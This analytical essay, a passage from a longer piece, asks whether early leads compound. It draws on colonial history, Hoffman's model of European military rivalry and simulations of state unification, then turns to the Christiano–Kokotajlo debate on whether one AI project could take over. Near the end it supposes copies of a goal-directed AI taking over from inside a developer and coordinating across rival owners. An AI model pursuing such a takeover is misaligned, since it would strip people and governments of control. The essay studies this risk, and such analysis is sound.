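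"Reversal of Fortune" dates the reversal in relative wealth among former European colonies to the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. In 1750, India still had more industrial production per head than the future United States. If plunder or disease had caused the reversal directly, it should have come soon after the conquests. The paper argues instead that where there were many people to tax or force into mines, Europeans kept or created systems for extracting wealth. In thinly populated places, they settled in large numbers and set up secure property rights for themselves. These differences mattered little until industrialisation, when a country needed many people to invest in new machinery.

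Among countries that Europeans never colonised, including those in Europe, the ones with more towns in 1500 are richer today. So the early leaders in this group kept some of their advantage.

The measurements are in dispute. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) uses a different measure of urbanisation that covers more places and finds a positive but statistically insignificant relationship between early and modern income. It also argues that the population figures don't properly measure density on farmable land.

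### Why the two studies disagree

| | Comin and colleagues | Acemoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 111 around the world | 41 or 91 former colonies |
| Measure for 1500 | Technologies in use | Share of people in towns, or people per unit of farmable land |
| Early leaders today | Richer | Poorer |
| Variation in modern income explained, by place | 18% | 19% (towns), 34% (density) |

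The biggest reason for the disagreement is the choice of countries. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest technology scores in 1500 and are now among the richest countries. In a worldwide sample, they are exceptions to the tendency of early leaders to stay ahead, but in a sample of former colonies, which leaves out Europe, they account for much of the opposite pattern.

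The two studies also differ in whose lead they track. The land that became the United States was poor in 1500, but most people who live there now have ancestors from places that were technologically advanced. When Comin and colleagues included scores for both places and ancestors in the same calculation, the ancestors' scores predicted modern income and the places' scores added almost nothing.

So the two results are mostly compatible. Groups with advanced technology in 1500 tended to stay ahead and took their advantage with them when they moved. The Aztecs, Incas and Mughals were well ahead of many of the other peoples whom Europeans later colonised, but that didn't protect them from an outsider. The second result therefore suggests that a forecast of how long a lead will last can be wrong if it leaves out rivals from outside the group being compared.

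### First movers in earlier growth transitions

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson uses a much longer timescale to forecast the effects of the next jump in growth. He treats the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as four times when growth became much faster. He says that the first to adopt each new way of growing gained on everyone else, but that their gains seem to have shrunk with each transition. He therefore expects only moderate inequality from the next one, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world."

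The post gives reasons for this trend but no figures for how much anyone gained. One reason is that people have become better at sharing information. Early humans couldn't pass a useful new ability on to other species, so it spread mainly as humans displaced those species, but a factory owner could buy a steam engine. Hanson also thinks that a small group finds it harder to displace others when they all depend on one another. He gives the example of Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much on the rest of western Europe, while western Europe as a whole gained a lot on outsiders.

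His remaining reason assumes that a first mover's advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of the time the economy takes to double. Farming economies took many human generations to double. An industrial economy that grows at 3 percent a year doubles in 23 years, or about one generation, so a family or nation with an advantage has little time to multiply.

This last reason might have the opposite effect for AI. Hanson expects a doubling time of a week to a month after the next transition. If a developer could start a new copy of an AI system in an hour, hundreds of generations would fit into a month. Hanson says this reason is sensitive to changes in generation times, and he puts more weight on the other two.

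Four transitions, two of them biological, are a very small sample for finding a trend. One reader objected that a company can keep an AI system's code on its own servers, whereas farming and industrial methods were hard to hide. If so, the trend towards sharing information might not continue. But Hanson at least considers whether first movers' gains were getting larger or smaller, which is an advantage over studying western Europe alone.

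### Inventing first or adopting widely

The researcher Jeffrey Ding compares winners and losers within the same industrial revolution. In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, he argues that a country gains economic power mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, and less by inventing it first or dominating one exciting new industry.

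One of his examples is a British process from the late 1700s for making cheap wrought iron. Iron goods were only a small share of British exports and didn't bring in large monopoly profits. The process's main effect on growth began around 1815, after it had led to precise machine tools and the wide use of iron machinery.

Between 1870 and 1914, the United States did better with machine tools than Britain, France and Germany, which all had stronger science and made very sophisticated tools. American manufacturers adopted machine tools across more industries and used them to make interchangeable parts, which drove the country's productivity growth. Ding thinks this happened because the United States had many ordinary mechanical engineers. Britain trained too few, and Germany's many engineers concentrated on theory and had weak links to industry. The number of American universities rose from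 fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many of them trained engineers.

If this is right, one country can lead in invention while another leads in economic power. An AI developer might have the best model for years while firms in another country make more use of slightly older ones. Ding suggests that AI may take about four decades to show up in national productivity. That estimate assumes that AI will spread like earlier general-purpose technologies, which people who expect an intelligence explosion deny.

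Ding chose industrial revolutions because they changed which countries were powerful, so his examples can't show how often wide adoption leads to power. But studying how adoption raises productivity requires places where adoption happened. His comparison also includes countries that did worse, such as Germany, which had plenty of engineers and still fell behind in using machine tools. He can therefore rule out the explanation that more engineers always means faster adoption. Geddes credits Skocpol for similarly including a few countries without revolutions, but thinks a larger random sample would be even better.

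Choosing a case for its outcome weakens claims about how often something happens more than it weakens evidence about how it happened. An investigator who finds a broken bolt in a crashed aircraft may be able to show that it caused the crash, but she can't say how dangerous such bolts are without checking aircraft that landed safely. Likewise, proof that British firms used the profits from their lead to pay for new inventions would be evidence of how Britain's lead grew, regardless of why the historian chose Britain.

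But the evidence has to show the process at work. The scholars who studied the five fast-growing countries had a plausible account of how labour repression could help growth, and they had seen the two together, but they hadn't shown that repression produced the growth.

Selection can also distort the study of a single case. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, gives reasons to worry about this even when researchers don't want to generalize. One is that extreme results usually need several causes to come together. Britain had coal, colonies, skilled craftsmen, a strong navy and an early lead, and a careful historian could probably find evidence that each of them helped. But Britain's history alone can't show how well it would have done without one of them, so even good evidence that its lead compounded wouldn't show how much of its success this explains.

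## Rivalry among European states and the question of who the actor is

The Dutch overtook Portugal, and Britain overtook the Dutch. The Habsburgs and the French each tried to dominate the continent and failed. Meanwhile, Europeans as a group kept gaining territory. If a military lead compounded in this period, rival European states held it as a group, and no single state could hold on to it.

Hoffman thinks rivalry among European states produced Europe's lead over other regions. On his account, Europe gained that lead partly because none of its states got far ahead of its neighbours.

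### Hoffman's tournament

Hoffman sets out this argument as a model in his 2012 paper *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* Two rulers can fight over a prize, such as territory, trade or glory. A ruler who wants to compete pays a fixed cost to set up an army or navy and a tax system to support it. He then decides how much effort to put into the war, and each unit of effort has a further cost. This includes political trouble, so the same regiment has a higher cost for a king whose nobles resist new taxes.

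Each ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total effort, which gives:

Expected gain = prize × (own effort ÷ total effort) − unit cost × own effort − fixed cost

Hoffman writes P for the prize, b for the fixed cost, and c₁ and c₂ for the two rulers' costs per unit of effort. Each ruler adds effort until another unit would cost more than it adds to his expected winnings. When both have done this, total effort is P/(c₁ + c₂), and the first ruler's chance of winning is c₂/(c₁ + c₂). His expected gain after costs is P × (c₂/(c₁ + c₂))² − b. If that is negative, he does better by staying out.

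If the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and each ruler pays 1 per unit of effort, total effort is 50, or 25 from each ruler. Each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50, and spends 25 on effort and 10 on the fixed cost. Each therefore expects to gain 15, so both fight.

Now suppose one ruler's unit cost is 3. If both fought, he would supply a quarter of the total effort. His one-in-four chance of the prize would be worth 25, but he would spend 18.75 on effort and still owe the fixed cost of 10. He would expect to lose 3.75, so he stays out, and the stronger ruler takes the prize for little more than the fixed cost.

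| Weaker ruler's unit cost | Total effort if both fight | Stronger ruler expects | Weaker ruler expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 33 | 34 | 1 |
| 3 | 25 | 46 | −3.75 |

In this model, weapons improve only through fighting. Each unit of effort is another chance to find a better gun or tactic, and rulers can copy the best one before the next war. More effort therefore brings faster improvement, but doubling it less than doubles the expected gain because only the best discovery counts.

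A ruler's dominance over his neighbours can therefore slow progress. As the weaker ruler's unit cost rises from 1 to 2, total effort falls by a third. Once that cost passes about 2.2, the weaker ruler stops fighting and neither side learns anything. The dominant ruler is richer and safer than before, but his weapons may fall behind those of distant states that are still fighting each other.

This result depends on fighting being the only source of improvement, and that stopped being true even in Europe. According to Scheidel's review of Hoffman's book, research and development kept military innovation going in the nineteenth century, when some of the old incentives for war were fading. A dominant AI developer could also keep doing research without a close rival. It might have less reason to hurry, but we can't tell from the model how much it would slow down.

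### Cheaper guns and faster fire

Hoffman (2011) collected the prices of cannons, handguns and gunpowder in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* to check that European weapons had improved. If gunmakers compete freely, the price of a gun will be close to the cost of making it, so when guns become cheaper compared with wages and raw materials, gunmakers must be getting more out of the same labour and metal. For example, if the price of a pistol halves over 70 years compared with everything needed to make it, productivity has grown by about 1 percent a year.

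Hoffman's price records are patchy but cover long periods. They include French cannons from 1463 to 1785, French muskets from 1475 to 1792 and English pistols from 1556 to 1706, along with shorter series for English cannons and muskets and a few German prices. He found that productivity grew rapidly well before the Industrial Revolution. This growth continued for centuries, which he says was almost unknown elsewhere in pre-industrial economies.

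Prices leave out improvements in how armies used their guns. In the 2012 paper, Hoffman estimates that the number of successful shots per French infantryman rose about tenfold between 1600 and 1750, as guns replaced pikes and soldiers got more reliable muskets that they could reload faster. That is about 1.5 percent a year, more than four times as fast as Britain's income per head grew between the 1690s and the 1830s.

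Falling prices can also mean that a monopoly has broken down. Charles I gave England's handgun makers a monopoly in 1631, and if they later lost the power to overcharge, prices would have fallen without any gain in productivity. Hoffman replies that the monopoly didn't work at first, because buyers could import muskets and village blacksmiths could make the simpler kinds. England restricted imports in 1661–2, but this would have raised prices towards the end of his series and hidden some of the productivity growth. He also leaves out warships, where Europe's advantage was probably greatest. His estimates therefore seem more likely to be too low than too high.

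These price series come from three European countries, so they can't show by themselves that Asian weapons improved more slowly. Hoffman therefore also uses evidence about what buyers and armies did. In 1572, Venetian gunfounders examined Ottoman cannons captured at the battle of Lepanto and decided that the metal was too poor to reuse without adding better metal. Rulers from the Middle East to East Asia hired European gunmakers and officers, and the Chinese emperor had Jesuit missionaries help with his cannons. Gábor Ágoston, a specialist on Ottoman weapons, thinks that Europe's technological advantage was minimal until the late seventeenth century, but he agrees that the experts travelled from Europe to the Ottomans and not the other way.

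### Four conditions and some objections

Hoffman derives four conditions for sustained improvement from the model. Rulers must fight often, spend heavily on their wars, use gunpowder weapons, and face few obstacles to adopting better weapons and tactics. Gunpowder matters because older weapons, such as bows, had less room to improve. The economist Dietz Vollrath, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, stresses that the learning happens only if rulers fight, so a large peacetime arsenal would not be enough.

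Hoffman argues that only western Europe met all four conditions for centuries. Scheidel's review of Hoffman's book describes what was missing elsewhere. China often had no rival of similar size, collected little tax and kept fighting steppe nomads with older methods. India had constant wars after the Mughal Empire declined, but local elites kept rulers from raising enough money. The Ottomans also raised too little revenue and still relied on cavalry and galleys.

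Japan shows most clearly how rivalry could end. Japanese armies discovered volley fire, in which rows of musketeers take turns shooting and reloading, about 20 years before western Europeans did. In the early seventeenth century the Tokugawa shoguns completed the country's unification and the civil wars stopped. By the end of that century, if not before, Japan's military technology had fallen behind Europe's.

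Hoffman knew which region had won when he chose his conditions, so selection on the outcome is a concern here too. He compares only a handful of regions, and any region that lost will have lacked something Europe had. But he derives the conditions from a model, which gives him less freedom than a historian who lists Europe's distinctive features. A stronger test would look for other groups of rivals that met all four conditions and check whether their weapons improved.

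The economic historian Jari Eloranta, reviewing Hoffman's book for EH.Net, finds the model persuasive but incomplete. He thinks Hoffman says too little about whether rulers financed their wars with taxes or loans. The Dutch and British could borrow cheaply from their own merchants, which he calls a huge advantage by the end of the eighteenth century. The model can represent cheap credit as a low unit cost, but it doesn't explain why some states had it. Eloranta also thinks natural resources such as coal helped determine who won.

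He is more doubtful about Hoffman's suggestion that military progress contributed to the Industrial Revolution. Cannon-making may have taught Europeans useful metalworking skills, but armies also took money and workers that industry could have used. The economic historian Guillaume Daudin notes in his own review that Hoffman doesn't claim war and empire made Europe richer, so the tournament explains conquest but not the Great Divergence.

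Scheidel's main objection to Hoffman concerns why Europe had so many rival states. Hoffman credits political history, including a warlike elite and the divisive influence of Christianity. Scheidel argues in his review that Hoffman neglects geography, since western Europe was far better protected than China from the horsemen of the Eurasian steppe. It was therefore less likely to be conquered by them, or to form a large empire to keep them out. Scheidel calls this a quibble, but it affects how useful the tournament is as a precedent. The tournament ends when one competitor gets too strong, so we need to know what prevented that in Europe.

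### Why one state didn't take over Europe

In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues used computer simulations to study why China tended to unify while Europe stayed divided. They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs in five-year steps until AD 1500.

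At each step, neighbouring hexagons may come into conflict, and fertile ones do so more often. If they belong to different states, the states go to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much all of its land can produce, not on output per person, so a state that has conquered more land is more likely to win its next war. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues give the example of Estonia in 1939, which had a higher income per head than the Soviet Union but could do almost nothing to resist annexation.

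Several things slow a state's growth. The winner of a war gains only one hexagon. Mountains and extreme temperatures make a stalemate more likely, and in a very rugged hexagon two equally strong states fight to a draw two times in three. Wars across the sea are rarer, and a state can use only a third of its overseas resources in them. Border hexagons can also break away, especially from states with long frontiers.

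The simulations measure unification with an index that is 1 if a single state controls the whole region and 0.2 if five equal states share it. Averaged over 30 runs, China's index passes 0.5 after about 1,500 years and approaches 1 by the end. Europe's is still about 0.2 after 2,500 years.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues then changed the geography to find out what caused the difference.

| Simulated geography | Result |
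|---|---|
| Real barriers and farmland | China unifies and Europe stays divided |
| Real barriers, equally fertile land everywhere | Almost the same |
| Real farmland, no barriers | China unifies first, Europe a few centuries later |
| No barriers, equally fertile land everywhere | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

Hoffman had objected to explanations based on mountains because China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China's traditional farming region is more than 1,000 metres above sea level, compared with about 6 percent of Europe. The simulations suggest that the location of the mountains matters more than how much land they cover. China's are mostly in the south and west, which leaves a large, fertile plain in the north where one state can grow strong enough to conquer the rest. Europe's mountains and seas separate several regions of similar strength, such as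 France, Spain and Italy.

In both China and Europe, victories make later victories more likely by the same rule. In China this feedback usually leads to a single empire, while in Europe it produces several medium-sized states that can't easily conquer one another. So even if we knew that a lead compounds, we couldn't conclude that one actor will end up with everything. We would also need to know how many others are growing at the same time and what protects them until they are strong.

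The results hold up when Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use other farmland data and other rules for how states choose whom to fight. But they defined China as the land south of the Great Wall, a boundary that Chinese states built themselves. A region that was once convenient for an empire to rule may be unusually easy to unify. Other boundaries might reduce the contrast with Europe, though they seem unlikely to remove it.

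Favorable geography didn't keep China permanently unified. Between 221 BC and 1911, it was unified for 1,142 of 2,132 years, just over half the time. Europe's geography didn't prevent the Roman Empire, which the simulations produce only under special conditions. The simulations also fail to produce anything like the Mongol Empire, and in them large states form faster in Africa and the Americas than they did in reality.

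The model leaves out three things that matter for the comparison with AI: states' ability to form alliances and plan ahead, improvements in their weapons, and any effect on their wealth of being in a divided rather than a unified region. It therefore doesn't include Hoffman's tournament. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out that they can explain Europe's division without the tournament, but they think the two explanations could be combined, with geography keeping the rivals separate and wars between them improving their weapons.

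They expect alliances would strengthen their results. In Europe, weaker states could join forces against whichever one threatened to dominate, as they did against Louis XIV and Napoleon. In China, once one state controlled the northern plain, the others had little chance even together and did better to submit. In the third century, for example, the southern kingdoms of Wu and Shu held off the northern kingdom of Wei only until Wei recovered its strength. This is plausible, but the simulations don't test it. Alliances can also help an attacker, as they helped Cortés in Mexico.

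### What counts as a state in AI

Hoffman's rulers and the simulated states could all tax, fight and take land. It is much less clear who the equivalent actors are in AI, and the size of the lead depends on who they are.

Suppose the best American developer is two months ahead of another American developer and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. The leading company's lead is then two months, but the United States leads China by eight. If the second American company allied with the Chinese one, the leading company would be only two months ahead of the alliance. A claim that "the leader" will pull away could therefore be true if it refers to the United States but false if it refers to the company.

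A company depends on a government for its legal rights and physical protection, and that government can tax it, regulate it or take it over. This complicates treating a company as the actor, even though it looks like the natural choice because companies train the models. European trading companies had the same weakness, even though some of them had armies. According to Scheidel's summary of Hoffman, well-armed private ventures did most to turn Europe's military advantage into dominance overseas. The English East India Company conquered much of India, but the British government gradually took control of the company and took over its territory in 1858.

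A country is closer to an early modern state than a company is, since it has an army and can raise taxes. But it may be less unified than a single company because its AI developers compete with one another, and Davidson argues that competition inside a country helps technology spread. To keep a national lead, a government would have to control its own companies as well as watch its foreign rivals.

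Countries or companies could also form a coalition. It would have more money, researchers and chips than any member has alone, but the members would have to agree on what to share and trust one another to keep it secret.

### Could a project do what a state could?

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed about this in 2019, in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post on soft takeoff. Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods if progress accelerated. But he doubted that a single project could do the same.

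One of his reasons was that, if computing power decides who makes progress, a project with more of it than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending. Christiano thought an actor that big would be a coalition of states rather than a project. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would only need more computing power than each rival, not more than all of them combined. Christiano found this hard to believe as well. He argued that if being the largest project were valuable enough to win the world, investors should already be putting far more money into it, so the largest project's small size would imply an enormous market failure.

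Another participant made a similar point by calculating that a project spending a billion dollars a year had about one hundred-thousandth of the world's income, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the whole world. Anyone who assumes a project only three doublings away from taking over has skipped most of what they need to explain. Kokotajlo had based his 30-year estimate of a decisive lead on great powers, and he agreed that a smaller actor would need a longer lead. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably conquer the world of 1920 but was less sure about the world of 1970.

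Christiano's other main reason was trade. Suppose ten projects each make one useful discovery a month. Nine of them sell each other the right to use their discoveries, so each of the nine has nine new discoveries a month. The tenth keeps its discoveries secret and buys none, so it has only its own and falls far behind.

Kokotajlo's leader would keep its own discoveries secret but still buy other people's, which would give it ten discoveries a month, one more than any rival. It would have difficulty paying for them, since it would earn nothing from its own. Kokotajlo expected investors, a parent company or a government to cover the losses for a few years. Christiano's objection suggests that covering them would get harder as the economy sped up, because projects that sold their technology could reinvest the income. As Kokotajlo put it, anyone rich enough to fund the leading project one year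 might be a relative pauper three years later. He accepted that a secretive project's lead would shrink as its share of the funding shrank.

There are two ways around this. Wei Dai, who also took part in the discussion, pointed out that a company can earn income by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Customers might still learn something from what the product does. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax the whole AI-driven economy and give the money to one secretive project, whose budget would then grow as fast as everyone else's. But the project would depend on the powers of a state, so this supports the part of Kokotajlo's argument that Christiano had already accepted.

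They also disagreed about whether everyone else could unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought a coalition that included much of the world would have trouble keeping its discoveries from the leading project, because it would leak secrets much as a whole economy does. To prevent this, it would probably have to put a few people in charge, and then it would resemble another large project. Christiano saw no need for that. He expected a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, in which firms use one another's technology and pay for it. If the leader also had to pay, he didn't see what advantage it would have over other companies with private technology.

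Kokotajlo's argument about leaks seems right for a coalition that tries to win by doing better research, but a coalition could use other methods. The states that fought Napoleon didn't need to keep military secrets from him as long as they could put enough soldiers in the field. Governments that feared an AI developer could cut off its supply of chips, seize its data centres or threaten its home country. Kokotajlo himself doubted that a company could take over the world by selling products, because before long someone would nationalise it, tax it or copy it.

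He also doubted that the weaker projects would unite. He said that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could usually defeat the strongest one together, but that they don't normally try. He expected two or three alliances of almost equal strength instead. European history only partly supports him. States combined against the strongest power several times, but often only after it had begun to threaten them. A coalition that forms this slowly might be too late if the lead is decisive within months.

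Kokotajlo answered the argument about size by noting that small groups have taken control of much larger ones. His example was Cortés, who arrived in Mexico with less than one hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later. Cortés relied on his allies' armies, so an AI project that copied him would have to win over officials, generals or other companies, but it would not first have to double in size 17 times.

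This kind of capture could also happen inside a coalition or a national project. A later participant suggested that even if the American government helped to run the leading AI developers, their leaders might become far more powerful than any company director is today. The country would be the actor internationally, but a few people might decide what it did. Christiano and Kokotajlo could then both be right, since only a state might be able to pull far enough ahead and a small group might still end up in control of it.

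Both mostly counted actors by who owns or governs them. But one of Kokotajlo's original worries was that an AI with goals of its own might take over from inside the leading project. Thousands of copies of a single model could work for rival companies and governments at the same time. The owners would still be the actors that mattered if each copy served only its own user, but if the copies pursued a common goal, the rivalry between their owners might do little to restrain them. Swiss mercenaries fought for several kings, but early modern Europe had no close equivalent to these copies, so evidence on whether they act together has to come from AI systems themselves.

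## Tests and incidents involving many AI agents

An early modern ruler who wanted more shipwrights, gunners or naval officers had to hire people who already had the skills or wait while others learned them. In 1697, Peter the Great of Russia set out for western Europe to learn how to build a navy. He worked for about four months in the Dutch East India Company's shipyard in Amsterdam, studied ship design in England and hired several hundred foreign specialists. One of them, the Scottish mathematician Henry Farquharson, taught at the school of mathematics and navigation that opened in Moscow in 1701. Russia won its first major naval battle in 1714, 17 years after Peter's journey began.

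Each additional officer also took years to train. From 1677, a man had to spend at least three years at sea and pass an examination to become a lieutenant in the English navy. When an experienced officer died, most of his knowledge was lost.

A trained AI model is a file, so a new copy has all the original's skills as soon as it has hardware to run on. A developer that improves the model can replace every old copy with the new version. Training the model is slow and expensive, but the developer does it once, however many copies it runs.

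### How many copies the training computers could run

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough computers to run a great many copies. Companies rarely publish computing figures for their most advanced models, but Meta published them for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that is well behind today's frontier.

Meta reported that the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also reported about 31 million chip-hours, which is 80 days if all 16,000 chips ran throughout. On that assumption, the chips together averaged about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second.

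Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Generating each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 810 billion operations. If the chips worked as efficiently as they did in training, they could generate about 590 billion tokens a day.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates the number of tokens in a day's work in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which is equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million for a full workday. The geometric mean of that range is about 2.5 million, which one copy could produce in 24 hours at 29 tokens a second. Dividing 590 billion tokens a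 day by 2.5 million gives about 235,000 copies.

| Assumption | Value used | Copies if it is ten times higher | Copies if it is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training computation | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations | 2.35 million | 23,500 |
| Training time | 80 days | 23,500 | 2.35 million |
| Operations per token | 810 billion | 23,500 | 2.35 million |
| Tokens per copy per day | 2.5 million | 23,500 | 2.35 million |

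A longer training time lowers the answer because spreading the same computation over more days requires fewer chips. Two tenfold errors in the same direction would change the answer by a factor of 100.

The estimate is probably somewhat high, because chips usually do less useful work when they generate text than when they train a model. If they did a quarter as much, the estimate would fall to just under 60,000 workers. Some researchers instead divide the available computing power by that of a human brain, which Epoch takes to be 10¹⁵ operations a second for this purpose. That method gives only 5,500 workers for Meta's chips. Nobody knows the right figure for a brain, though, and the token method at least starts from work that a model has done.

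OpenAI has many more chips than Meta used for Llama. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's hardware for running models was equivalent to 480,000 H100s in 2025 and could support about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. In an earlier interview quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Davidson predicted 3 million copies of GPT-5, which is well inside that range.

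These numbers don't show that AI could do millions of people's jobs, because Epoch counts workers only for tasks that AI can already do. Llama 3.1 would fail at many tasks however many copies Meta ran. But Epoch points out that the leading AI companies have only about 10,000 employees between them. A developer that could run competent AI researchers on even a small part of its hardware would have far more researchers than it could ever have hired.

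Copies of an AI model can also work faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast is about models that don't exist yet and depends on large improvements in efficiency.

### Chips, electricity and work that can't be split

Each H100 uses up to 700 watts, and the rest of the data centre can roughly double that. At 1,400 watts per chip, Meta's 16,000 chips would draw about 22 megawatts, or just under 100 watts per copy, close to what a resting human body uses. At the same rate, 480,000 H100s would draw nearly 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. The electricity for one copy therefore costs little, but supplying enough power for millions of copies is a serious constraint.

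Chips are also scarce, and AI copies used for research compete for them with paying customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

Running more copies of an AI model doesn't speed up steps that have to be done one after another. Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on such steps. If 90 copies split the rest, the project takes 11 days. With a million copies, it still takes slightly more than 10. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review of new code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now that Claude writes most of it.

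### Whether a group does better than one agent

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. Several agents can divide a task, but they then have to explain their work to one another and combine it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first kind the agents worked separately, in the second they talked to each other, in the third they answered to a coordinator, and in the fourth they did both of the last two. The experiment covered nine models and six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

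| Tasks (Kim and colleagues) | Worst team compared with one agent | Best team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because different agents can search news, company filings and other sources at the same time. Making a wall in Minecraft takes a single agent three consecutive steps: looking up the recipe, moving the right blocks into place and crafting the wall. The teams gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents and used up their budget on messages, although the agent doing the crafting could easily have checked both.

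Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues report that teams of separate agents amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about four-fold for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that mistakes caused. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share that a single agent failed. The results for software repair and command-line work come from just 20 tasks for each combination, so small differences there don't mean much.

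Tests on a fixed budget suit a company that wants the cheapest way to do a job, but a developer with thousands of spare copies needs to know whether using more of them gets better results. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) offers some evidence from simulated household tasks done by a team of a planner, an agent that carried out the plan and a critic. The team didn't beat a single agent on an equal budget. When the team had two to three times as much computing, it only tied, and both solved 73.9 percent of the tasks.

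*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents two different features to add to the same program. The agents could message each other but couldn't see each other's code. A pair succeeded only if the agents' changes fitted together and both features passed their tests. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of the 652 tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

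Letting the agents talk reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise their success rate. One pair agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42 percent, the main cause was that one agent acted as if it had never received the other's clearly stated plan. In another 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised.

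A smaller experiment with 46 tasks found that success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four. If each extra agent added another feature, and every feature had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have fallen only to about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four. The extra decline suggests that coordination itself got harder.

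The agents in *CooperBench* couldn't read each other's code, which put them at a disadvantage to human programmers, who normally can. Khatua and colleagues also measured only whether the agents succeeded, although speed is often the reason for using a team. *CooperBench* therefore shows that a few good agents don't automatically make a good team, but not that a well-organised group of agents would be useless.

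Anthropic's demonstration from April 2026 is more favourable to groups. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem and shared their findings on a forum. After a combined 800 hours, they had closed 97 percent of the gap between a poor result and the target. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the people, and the article gives no result for a single agent with 800 hours, so we can't tell how much working as a group helped. But nine agents can work a combined 800 hours in less than four days, while one would need more than a month.

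For some jobs, the best group size may be modest. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. A developer in a hurry might still choose a larger group, accepting higher token use per agent to finish sooner.

Kim and Khatua both tested models from 2025, and developers have good reason to fix these weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that companies will stop relying on clever instructions to organise their agents and will train them to cooperate instead. Khatua and colleagues saw some pairs of agents divide the work and negotiate successfully, though not reliably.

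### When copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model have had the same training, so they may be wrong about the same things, whereas a hundred people who disagree can sometimes correct one another.

Most research on shared mistakes compares different models. Their mistakes are often alike, even though different models ought to be more varied than copies of one model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

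*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

The difference matters a great deal for large groups. If all forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have the same correlation, averaging their forecasts is never better than averaging those of 1 ÷ correlation independent forecasters, however large the group. That limit is five independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.3 at 0.77. The models' correlation probably exaggerates how much they share misconceptions, because a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from different questions.

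Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of more accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong. In one dataset, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection.

How much this matters depends on whether someone can check the answers. On 98.4 percent of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote couldn't identify which one. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a thousand attempts and keep the one that works. For a legal judgment or a military plan, there may be no such test until it is too late to change the decision.

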